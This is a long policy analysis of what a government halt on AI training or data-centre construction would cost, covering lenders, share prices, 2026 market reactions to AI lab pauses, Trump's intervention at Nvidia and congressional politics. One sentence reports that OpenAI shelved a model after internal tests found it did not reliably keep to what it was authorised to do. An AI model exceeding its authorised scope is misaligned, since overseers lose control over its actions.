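Laboratories might welcome part of a construction halt. Under several of its contracts, Anthropic pays only for capacity the supplier delivers, so it would owe nothing for computers in buildings that never opened. World Journal suggests that new limits on data centres in the next Congress could release Anthropic and OpenAI from some of the hundreds of billions of dollars in payments they have promised. A training halt, by contrast, would leave them paying for computers they had planned to use for research.

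A full halt would also take away models that businesses already use. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Many of them would have to return to older models or hire people to do the work. This part of the cost hardly existed in 2024 and is growing faster than any other.

### How an ordered halt differs from a bust

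Unlike a bust, a halt can leave customers' demand for AI intact. That advantage is smaller if the government imposes the halt during a bust. The fall in rents suggests that demand for chips was weaker in November than in October.

The government can also choose how quickly a halt reduces spending. If a construction halt removed 0.8 percent of GDP in one quarter, it would take about 3.2 points off that quarter's annualised growth. If the government instead banned only new projects and let companies finish those under way, and spending fell evenly over two years, the same loss would take 0.4 points off annualised growth in each of eight quarters. Most economists would struggle to see an effect that small in the data.

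A halt that let companies complete unfinished projects would also preserve much of the lenders' protection, because Meta's guarantee in Louisiana and Nvidia's in Ohio start only when the buildings open. But the country would end up with many more AI computers, which would defeat part of the halt's purpose if the danger is close.

Advance notice of a halt would give builders time to find other work and lenders time to prepare, but companies might rush to start projects or finish training runs before the deadline. A government could limit the rush by exempting only projects that had begun before the announcement. Shares would still fall on the day of the announcement, whatever the deadline.

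Compensation could cover some of the losses. The government could easily afford to pay lenders the $50 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh thinks they would lose if the boom ended now, although he was considering a boom that ends in disappointment, and a halt could cause larger losses. Shareholders' losses, at $20 trillion, would be too large to cover. American courts usually require the government to pay when it takes property, but not when it merely restricts what owners may do with it, so Congress would have considerable freedom to decide whether to compensate. If lenders came to expect payment, though, they would lend more freely before the halt, and compensating them would cost more.

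The Federal Reserve could announce emergency lending on the same day as a halt, which it could not do in a bust that nobody saw coming. In 2020 it promised to buy companies' bonds, and investors started buying them again before the Fed had bought many. Emergency lending would help solvent companies that could not borrow during a panic, but it would not rescue a company whose only asset was a half-built data centre.

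A halt is worse than a bust in two respects, because it affects every frontier company on the same day and its end date is uncertain. Buyers could price a bankrupt telecom company's cable in 2002 because they could estimate future demand. During a halt, the price of a stranded data centre would depend on when politicians lifted the halt, and its chips would age in the meantime. A two-year halt would use up a third of a chip's six-year life. Buyers may therefore wait, and lenders would recover less. The government could reduce the uncertainty by setting review dates or publishing conditions for lifting the halt, but it cannot honestly promise an end date if nobody knows when the danger will pass.

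### A plan for stranded data centres

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) expects Congress to scramble after a crash and shelve any reform that takes time to design, so he wants legislators to debate the options now. He directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. The paper deals with a crash from over-investment and does not discuss a government-ordered halt.

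His main idea for the buildings is a public cloud, which means computing that the government owns and offers at a reasonable price:

1. Weaker cloud companies and the special-purpose vehicles behind data centres go bankrupt, and courts may auction their assets at steep discounts.
2. Congress authorises public research centres, chiefly the Energy Department's national laboratories, to buy some of the data centres. They take care not to bid up the prices.
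3. Researchers use the machines through the National AI Research Resource, a programme that the National Science Foundation currently runs as a pilot.

Ramzanali also wants public money for AI research in fields such as medicine and weather forecasting, because companies would probably cut their support for it after a crash. He proposes helping workers through broader unemployment insurance and a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed millions of people on public projects. He opposes a bailout of AI companies and their lenders. If the government does help a company, he thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares.

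Much of this would also apply to a halt, because relief for builders works the same way whatever stopped the building. After a training halt, a public cloud could take over chips that nobody else wanted and use them for permitted research. Inspectors could easily check what ran on these government-owned machines. After a construction halt, public laboratories would need an exemption to finish a half-built site.

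The rule against bailouts suits a halt less well than an ordinary crash. Lenders can be told after an ordinary crash that they made a bad bet, but after a halt they could argue that the government caused their losses by banning a legal business. They would also fight the halt harder if they expected to recover nothing. The public cloud could become a compromise, since a government that is almost the only bidder can set how much lenders recover through the price it pays.

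### Whether a halt gets harder every year

Some opponents of a pause argue that it will become harder to defend as AI supplies more of economic growth. Supporters often say they favour technology in general and make an exception only for AI, which sounds reasonable while AI is one industry among many. In simple growth models, however, AI that can replace human labour makes the economy grow perhaps ten times as fast. AI would then produce most innovation and most improvements in living standards, so stopping it would stop nearly all growth. On this view, pausing AI today resembles pausing electricity in 1880, when it was formally one technology among many.

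The arithmetic supports the argument if growth accelerates. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year and a two-year pause brought it back to 3 percent, the economy would end up 12 percent smaller than without the pause. The AI boom now adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, so losing all of it for two years would leave the economy only about 1.4 percent smaller.

But AI's current share of growth is weak evidence that this is beginning. That share comes mostly from data-centre construction and rising share prices, while the argument is about what AI itself would produce. An economy can depend heavily on building data centres without its productivity growing any faster.

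A pause also wouldn't bring AI's contribution down to zero, because companies would keep finding uses for existing models. In Bayesian Investor, McCluskey expects robotics to advance almost as fast during a pause as without one. He thinks current AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for it, the remaining engineering is fairly ordinary, and robot makers would compete with fewer AI laboratories for computing power. He may be too optimistic, because advanced robots also need large training runs, often in simulated worlds, and a pause that limited the supply of chips would slow their development.

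The electricity comparison combines two kinds of loss, immediate unemployment and lost future growth. Pausing electricity in 1880 would have put few people out of work but made later generations much poorer. Losing future growth is a serious moral objection to a pause, but it doesn't cause a recession. In the example above, the economy keeps growing at 3 percent. Voters rarely punish a government for the loss of growth they have never experienced. Shareholders do notice, because they paid for the expected growth when they bought their shares, so the political effect comes mainly through share prices.

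People might also value extra growth less once they have had more of it. A country that had grown by 10 percent a year for five years would be about 60 percent richer and could afford to wait while researchers checked that the next model was safe. The argument therefore makes a good case that delay raises the economic cost of a pause, but a weaker one that the public will become less willing to accept that cost.

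### If a bust came first

A halt could cost less after a bust, because it would take away only the share value and construction that remained. If a bust had already eliminated 80 percent of data-centre construction, for example, the direct cost of a construction halt would fall from 0.5–1 percent of GDP to 0.1–0.2 percent.

Some weaker companies already show signs of strain. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that Nvidia cut its commitments to young cloud companies from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on those companies finding other financing. One of them, Nscale, told investors that its debt had grown from $137 million in June to $5.5 billion in September and that it needed more cash. But the largest companies have barely reduced their spending plans, and they would have to cut deeply before a halt became much cheaper.

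A government in a recession may also protect the industry more. In the winter of 2008–2009, the Bush and Obama administrations used public money to keep General Motors and Chrysler in business because they feared losing more jobs. Ramzanali cites a 2025 executive order that already encourages federal agencies to offer data-centre developers loans, guarantees and tax incentives. He also cites an analysis in which J.P. Morgan finds no obvious private source for $1.4 trillion of planned AI investment and suggests that governments might help fill the gap. Officials who had just spent public money to restart data-centre construction would be reluctant to ban it.

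A rescue can come with conditions. The federal government replaced General Motors' chief executive and owned about 60 percent of the company after its bankruptcy. It could demand limits on training in return for saving an AI company. It also lets some large companies go bankrupt, as it did with WorldCom in 2002.

A bust might also weaken support for a halt, because many people would conclude that AI had never been powerful enough to be dangerous. Bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply, so more groups could afford to train models and inspectors would have more places to watch. A bust would almost certainly lower the cost of a halt, but it could make one more or less likely.

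### Signs that the barrier is rising or falling

Several published numbers show whether the economic barrier to a halt is growing.

| Sign | Recent value | What a further rise would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic AI investment as a share of GDP | About 0.5–1% in late 2026 | A construction halt removes more work |
| Share of the five biggest spenders' capex that new borrowing pays for | 9% in 2024, about a third in the year to mid-2026 | Lenders lose more |
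| The same companies' capex as a share of the cash from their businesses | About half in 2024, 95% over the latest four quarters | Building depends more on outside investors |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Losses are more likely to restrict credit elsewhere |
| Weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 | About 40% at the end of 2025 | Households lose more wealth |
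| Customers who bring Anthropic $100,000 or more a year | More than 11,900 in September 2026 | A full halt disrupts more businesses |

The first and fifth signs mainly affect how deep a recession would be, while the second and fourth affect whether it would become a financial crisis. Bank exposure is the hardest to interpret because it includes very safe loans. Regular figures on what life insurers and private credit funds hold, and on how much those funds have borrowed from banks, would be more useful than the $1 trillion total.

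The third sign, capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow, may already have passed 100 percent. In June, Epoch AI projected that five hyperscalers would together cross that level in the third quarter of 2026.

Chip rents are also worth watching, though a fall in rents would reduce some costs of a halt and raise others. Lower rents discourage new construction and reduce AI share prices, so a construction halt would destroy less value. But they would also make it harder to rent out chips freed by a training halt, and leave lenders to existing data centres with less protection.

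## How markets and governments reacted to pauses and falling AI shares

Between August and November 2026, AI companies slowed some of their own work, AI shares fell steeply, and President Trump stepped in to help Nvidia. Nobody ordered a halt, but these months show how investors and officials reacted when AI work slowed or AI shares fell. McCluskey had to assume those reactions in the model.

### Four slowdowns and the days after them

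On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In this part of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause on training and testing its most capable models. Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

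| Date | What slowed | S&P 500 that day | Nasdaq that day | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Part of OpenAI's training, for two weeks | −0.7% | −1.3% | Both rose 0.2% the next day |
| 12 September | Nothing yet, only a call to slow down | −0.5% (Monday) | −0.6% (Monday) | Nasdaq at a record on 21 September |
| By 25 September | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | +0.5% | +0.5% | Both fell on Monday 28 September |
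| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | −0.8% | −0.9% | Both at records on 6 October |

The August fall had other causes too. *US stocks fall for 3rd straight day as bond yields, oil weigh* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) attributes it to inflation worries, as oil prices rose and the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007. Higher yields hurt AI shares more than most because most of their expected profits are far in the future. The memory maker Sandisk lost 9 percent and the chip designer Marvell nearly 8 percent. But the VIX, which measures how much investors expect stock prices to swing, closed below 16, which is low.

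If OpenAI announced the pause after trading ended, markets could first react the next day, when shares rose. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026) attributes that rise to good company profits and a Treasury Department move that could ease pressure in the bond market. Whatever the timing of the announcement, the pause had no visible effect of its own.

Markets did react to the essay. The main index of chip shares fell 5.9 percent the following Monday, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The Nasdaq fell as much as 1.3 percent but recovered more than half of that by the close, so early reports of a 1 percent fall overstate the day's loss. Oil prices had jumped after a drone attack closed a Saudi pipeline, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. RTTNews thinks the wider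 market mostly followed the oil price, but that can't explain why chip makers lost about ten times as much as the Nasdaq.

The index fell so little because other shares rose. Software companies gained 3.3 percent that day. AI threatens to replace some of their products, so slower progress benefits them. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that Meta and Alphabet were up about 2 percent in the morning. Both spend heavily on chips, and investors may have thought that a slower race would let them spend less. In McCluskey's model, by contrast, a pause cuts the hyperscalers' value by a third.

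The loss was gone within a week. The Nasdaq ended that week 0.7 percent higher, even though the Federal Reserve raised rates, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Close Mixed Following Choppy Trading Day* (2026). On 21 September it closed at a record, 3 percent above its level before the essay, and AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, jumped 9.9 percent, according to STL.News' *U.S. Stocks End Higher After Volatile Week* (2026). However, chip shares had been weak since June. NDTV reported around this time that the chip index, which had doubled in the first half of the year, was 19 percent below its 22 June peak.

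The market reactions to OpenAI's two decisions in late September are hard to separate, because Monday the 28th was both the first trading day after the weekend's news coverage of the pause and the day of the Astra report. On Friday the 25th, shares rose as oil got cheaper, and the cloud company Akamai gained 3.2 percent on an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic. At least one frontier laboratory was therefore still buying more computing power.

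Shares fell that Monday, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) cites Trump's rejection of an Iranian plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and a 10-year Treasury yield of 5.25 percent. Nvidia rose 1.7 percent, having just announced another $150 billion of share buybacks. The announcement could have hidden a small loss from the OpenAI news, but hardly a large one.

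The S&P 500 then set a record on 6 October. At the 9 October close reported in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/9/2026* (2026), it was 0.9 percent higher than on the day before OpenAI's first announcement, and the Nasdaq was 2.7 percent higher. OpenAI, the leading AI company, had paused its training twice between those dates.

### Why the pauses say little about an ordered halt

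None of the four slowdowns stopped the spending that supports AI share prices, so the calm market reaction doesn't prove that markets would take a halt calmly. OpenAI kept renting computers while it wasn't training on them, and nobody cancelled a data centre. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026 were almost the same in October as in July. A two-week pause in training takes up less than 4 percent of a year, and investors may expect the company to catch up.

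A pause at one company also leaves its rivals free to continue. If OpenAI falls behind, Anthropic and Google gain customers, and an investor who owns the whole index loses little. An ordered halt would bind all of these companies, and OpenAI could not end it at will, as it could with its own pauses.

Amodei's essay comes closest to a test of how markets would react to a pause, because he wanted the whole industry to slow down. But investors did not know what he was asking for in practice, or whether anyone would do it. Dennis Dick of Triple D Trading told Reuters that it was "more of a hiccup for AI stocks as opposed to an eye-opener".

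McCluskey's model allows a rough estimate of how seriously investors took the essay. In the pause he models, chip companies lose 56 percent of their value. If investors expected the same loss, a 5.9 percent fall means they thought such a pause had become about 10 percentage points more likely. The S&P 500 loses 27.8 percent in his model, so the same calculation for its 0.5 percent fall gives less than 2 points. The two results should agree if investors had his scenario in mind, so they probably expected something milder, in which Nvidia would lose orders but little harm would come to anyone else. Since oil and interest rates also moved shares that day, even the 2 points may be too high.

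The market reactions were small mainly because investors thought a real halt unlikely, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if one became certain. They do show the order in which shares would fall: chip makers would fall first and lose the most.

Delays to public share sales worried investors more than the research itself. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Anthony Saglimbene of Ameriprise called this "the warning shot" and told NDTV that all bets were off if Anthropic also delayed its share sale. Public share sales raise money for computing and require companies to disclose their accounts. A halt that scared investors away from these sales could reduce spending on data centres even if construction remained legal.

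### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell heavily soon afterwards, for reasons that had little to do with the pauses. On 7 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the chip designer Broadcom was arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI. The next day the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had signalled. Chip shares fell 3.4 percent and Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, fell 5.5 percent, according to The Business Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq end lower as crude prices jump, chip stocks weigh* (2026).

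Chip makers' shares lost less that day than after Amodei's essay, but this time they did not recover. On 16 October the Nasdaq fell another 2.1 percent, and both it and the S&P 500 finished their worst week in months, as ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026) reported. By 20 November, Nvidia had fallen by nearly half from its early October record.

Torsten Slok of Apollo had warned in a note of 29 August that the Nasdaq 100 could fall by as much as 50 percent if AI spending did not pay off. In September, Nvidia's shares traded at 16 times the profit that analysts expected over the next year, compared with an average of 33 times over the previous four years, according to NDTV. That is not a high price for a company growing so fast. Investors seem to have accepted the profit forecasts for the coming year but doubted those for later years.

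Matt Maley of the brokerage Miller Tabak thought investors were growing sceptical about how long AI spending could last as interest rates rose, Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers* reports. After the Democratic landslide in November's midterm elections, fears of slower data-centre building also weighed on the sector, according to *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

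In September, news that laboratories would develop models more slowly lowered chip makers' share prices for about a week, whereas news that OpenAI was earning less than it had suggested began a slide that lasted more than a month. Investors seem to care more about whether customers will pay for AI than about how quickly it improves, at least while they expect improvement to continue. If that is right, a training halt that left sales intact could lower share prices by less than McCluskey's 27.8 percent. But the two kinds of news are linked, because many of the sales that investors count on depend on models that don't exist yet.

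### How Nvidia's chief executive lost his job and got it back

On 12 November Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for decades, resigned over relationships that included one with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia's shares fell about 30 percent over the next six trading days and pulled down the rest of the market. Nvidia's chairman publicly ruled out Huang's return.

President Trump at first proposed Tim Cook, the former Apple chief executive, as Huang's successor. According to a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, he became more convinced that Nvidia needed Huang after he saw the market's response and heard from other executives, including Musk. On Friday 20 November he argued for Huang's return at a press conference. Over the weekend the vice-president and other senior officials told board members that the attorney general did not consider Huang a legal danger to the company.

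Trump joined Sunday's board meeting by phone. One source said Trump pushed harder for Huang's return than Huang did (Basu, 2026, *Nvidia's one-man board*). Trump also told the board that his administration would not punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*.

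On Monday 23 November, before the stock market opened, the board announced that Huang was back. Nvidia's shares rose as much as 37 percent during the day and closed about 31 percent higher, the largest one-day gain in market value ever recorded by an American company. The S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent. If Nvidia still made up about 7 percent of the index, it contributed a little over 2 percentage points of that gain, and most of the gain came from other companies, many of which had fallen with Nvidia the previous week.

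The percentage rise makes the recovery look larger than it was, because a share that falls 30 percent has to rise 43 percent to regain its earlier price. Nvidia had also lost about a quarter of its value between early October and Huang's resignation. If the record price was 100, the shares stood at roughly 74 when he resigned, 52 on 20 November and 68 after the rebound. Trump's intervention reversed most of the loss since the resignation, but none of the earlier loss.

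On Wednesday the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4 percent, Nvidia 8.9 percent and Micron 11.8 percent, according to the Greek news site Flash. Van Luu of Russell Investments said investors now realised that scrutiny of the AI industry would increase. Luca Paolini of Pictet Asset Management said you can bring back a chief executive but not the mood.

### What moved the president

Basu calls the intervention a de facto bailout of the AI industry. If that description is fair, a president saw AI shares collapse and used his office to stop the fall, which supports at least a version of the fourth premise of the argument against a halt.

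The order of events supports this reading. Trump was close to Huang and had defended him when the board opened its investigation, but he suggested a replacement as soon as Huang had gone. He changed his mind while the shares were falling. Afterwards he told the Wall Street Journal that the market's response "really shows the decision was right". He also said he doubted he would have succeeded if he had called the board a week and a half earlier, because conditions improved as the shares fell.

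That last remark is more about the board than about him, though. A falling share price puts pressure on directors whatever the president wants, and Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School named it and Trump's support as the two pressures on them. Trump may have wanted Huang back for other reasons and seen the fall as an opportunity.

Several other motives appear in the reporting.

**Rivalry with China.** Officials told the Journal that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance saw Huang as a champion of American open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt and which compete with Chinese ones. This motive is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of Chinese espionage around Huang, but Trump did not think the suspicion mattered.

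Huang was a friend and ally. Basu thinks Trump saw him as a fellow survivor, and that Huang's supporters appealed to the president's distrust of his own intelligence agencies.

Trump's investment accounts bought between $152,004 and $380,000 of Nvidia shares in September, Osmonbekov reports. A 31 percent rise is worth less than $120,000 even at the top of that range, and shares bought in September had fallen a long way before they rose. A purchase of Meta shares in August, worth up to $25 million according to Asianet Newsable, gave him a larger stake in AI shares overall. Both purchases are small relative to his fortune, which is in the billions.

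Trump likes to intervene in companies and says so. His administration took a 10 percent stake in Intel and obtained veto rights over some decisions at U.S. Steel. By one count, it has announced 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025. Most of these had nothing to do with a falling market, so he might have involved himself in Nvidia's leadership even if its shares had been stable.

The market was probably an important motive, and perhaps the decisive one, because it was the one that changed between 12 and 20 November. But the case is not a clean experiment. It also involves a president who treats share prices as a measure of his own success unusually often, which another president might not do.

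The case is relevant to a halt because Trump accepted a security risk. He vouched for Huang although his intelligence agencies had warned him about Chinese espionage around Nvidia and the government's investigations were still open. Senior Republicans objected. John Thune, who leads the Senate, promised strong export controls, and Newt Gingrich called for Congress to investigate, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). A president who sets aside warnings from his own agencies to revive AI shares might set aside warnings about frontier models too.

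However, bringing back one executive took only a weekend of phone calls and no public money. Refusing a halt would take even less effort, since a president only has to decline to sign one. The case is therefore better evidence of how Trump would respond to a request for a halt than of whether the government would spend heavily to save the industry. He also does not seem to have thought that he was trading safety for money, because he did not believe the warnings. A president who believed that the next model was dangerous would have to choose between the two.

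### The reasons officials gave for refusing a slowdown

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, while American shares were still close to their record. He wrote on social media that "the only one that is happy about it is China", NDTV reports. But Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, also rejected the plan and criticised what he called fearmongering and vicious competition.

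People who want a halt need to know whether they are facing an objection about China or one about the economy, because the two need different answers. The objection about China is that a halt would be useless or harmful if China did not join, however little it cost. A treaty with inspections could answer that objection but not a fear that Nvidia's shares might fall, and a fund to compensate shareholders and builders would do nothing about China.

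When officials have mentioned the economy, they have usually described it as something AI will improve. Trump's executive order on AI of January 2025 lists "economic competitiveness" among its aims, along with human flourishing and national security. Matthew Middleton, a White House spokesman, defended the government's stakes in companies by saying that they strengthen the economy, secure supply chains and protect national security. A government could believe these claims about future benefits without thinking that a pause would cause a recession.

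Sacks's November 2025 post was the clearest official warning of a recession, but it concerned the risk that investors might pull back, not a deliberate halt to AI.

If fear of a crash had been Trump's main reason for refusing Amodei in September, he could easily have said so, and many shareholders would have approved. Officials may hide their real reasons, since "China" sounds better in public than "the stock market", and Bloomberg describes AI as a central part of Trump's economic agenda. But Trump talks openly about share prices, and he cited them within hours as proof that he had been right about Huang.

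It is more likely that the government did not need the economic argument to dismiss a halt. Shares had barely moved after the essay, the government was under no pressure to act, and rivalry with China was reason enough. The economic argument would matter more if China agreed to a halt, but it is not yet known how an American government would respond in that case.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

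A year before the Nvidia affair, the administration had faced a more direct question about protecting AI companies. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a government "backstop" that would help the company borrow for chips and data centres. With a federal guarantee, lenders would accept a lower interest rate because taxpayers would repay them if OpenAI could not.

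The idea was immediately unpopular. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. On 6 November Sacks wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

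OpenAI had, however, asked for other help in a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025. It asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman said that support for American chip factories was different from a guarantee for OpenAI. He was right that they differ, but a tax credit for data centres would also have lowered OpenAI's costs at public expense.

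Sacks wrote that the United States had at least five major companies developing frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. That is a sound argument against rescuing a single laboratory, but it doesn't apply after a halt, which would put all of them in trouble at once. It also applies poorly to Nvidia, which has no rival of similar size.

This helps reconcile the two episodes. In 2025 the administration declined to promise money to one AI company among several, before any of them had failed. In 2026 it put pressure on a board to save the share price of a supplier that nearly all of them depend on. Neither episode shows that the government would pay the industry's debts. Lenders who expect compensation after a halt would be relying on a promise that officials have publicly refused to make.

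### Decisions that went against the industry

In the same months, American governments also made decisions that hurt AI companies or their shares. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, four days after Amodei's essay, at a time when data centres depended more than ever on borrowed money. The Fed acts independently of the president, but it is part of the government, and it put reducing inflation ahead of share prices.

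Trump did so too when he rejected the Iranian plan for the Strait of Hormuz on 28 September. Oil prices and bond yields rose, and the S&P 500 fell 0.8 percent, more than it had after the essay. On the day of Nvidia's rebound, the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling chips to several firms, including Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, because of suspected smuggling to China. These decisions cost investors far less than a halt would, but they show that the administration sometimes takes decisions that can lower share prices.

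In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for new data centres to connect to its electricity grid, which was the closest thing to a construction halt. Texas had seemed likely to be among the last to interfere, because Republicans govern it and its cheap land and energy had attracted a great deal of data-centre building.

A pause of this kind works more slowly than a ban. A developer can still build a data centre, but it earns nothing without electricity, so lenders are unlikely to finance it. Some developers can build their own gas power plants, and others can move to another state.

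Texas produces about 9 percent of US output. If it also had about 9 percent of the country's data-centre construction, and all of that stopped, the state would lose 0.5 to 1 percent of its output, the same share that the whole country would lose in a national construction halt. Existing approvals and developers' own power plants would keep the actual loss well below that. The larger part of the cost of a national halt would come from falling share prices, and Texas would avoid most of it because a pause in one state does not bring down share prices across the country.

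Grid approvals depend on whether there is enough electricity for everyone, so Texas did not have to decide whether frontier AI is dangerous. Electricity supply was already a familiar concern in the state, which suffered deadly blackouts in February 2021. Many towns and several other states have also blocked data centres, mostly in response to local complaints. Together, these decisions could slow construction considerably without a federal order to halt, but they would do little to stop laboratories from training new models in existing data centres.

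Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the winners included candidates who had promised to restrain data-centre building. An early sign came a year before in Georgia, where Democrats campaigned on power bills and won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity companies. The Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times attributes the Republican losses of 2026 partly to Trump's unpopularity and partly to voters' concerns about AI.

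These results are some evidence against the idea that voters will protect the AI boom because their retirement savings depend on it. People who had benefited from two years of rising AI shares still elected candidates who wanted to build less. But AI shares had been falling for about four weeks by election day. Some voters may have been punishing Trump for their losses, as Dean Baker would predict, while others may have been objecting to the data centres. The overall result doesn't show how many voters had each motive.

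A candidate can promise to restrain data centres without promising to halt frontier AI. Someone who opposes a noisy building that raises electricity bills may still want the United States to have the best models. That candidate might be satisfied if data centre owners paid for their own power plants, which would make the centres more expensive but not stop them.

The new Congress takes office in January 2027 with the widest Democratic majorities in decades. It could pass a moratorium on construction, but Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. Until his term ends in January 2029, a national halt by law requires either his agreement or the votes of many Republicans. Some of those Republicans have just seen colleagues lose their seats partly because voters were worried about AI.
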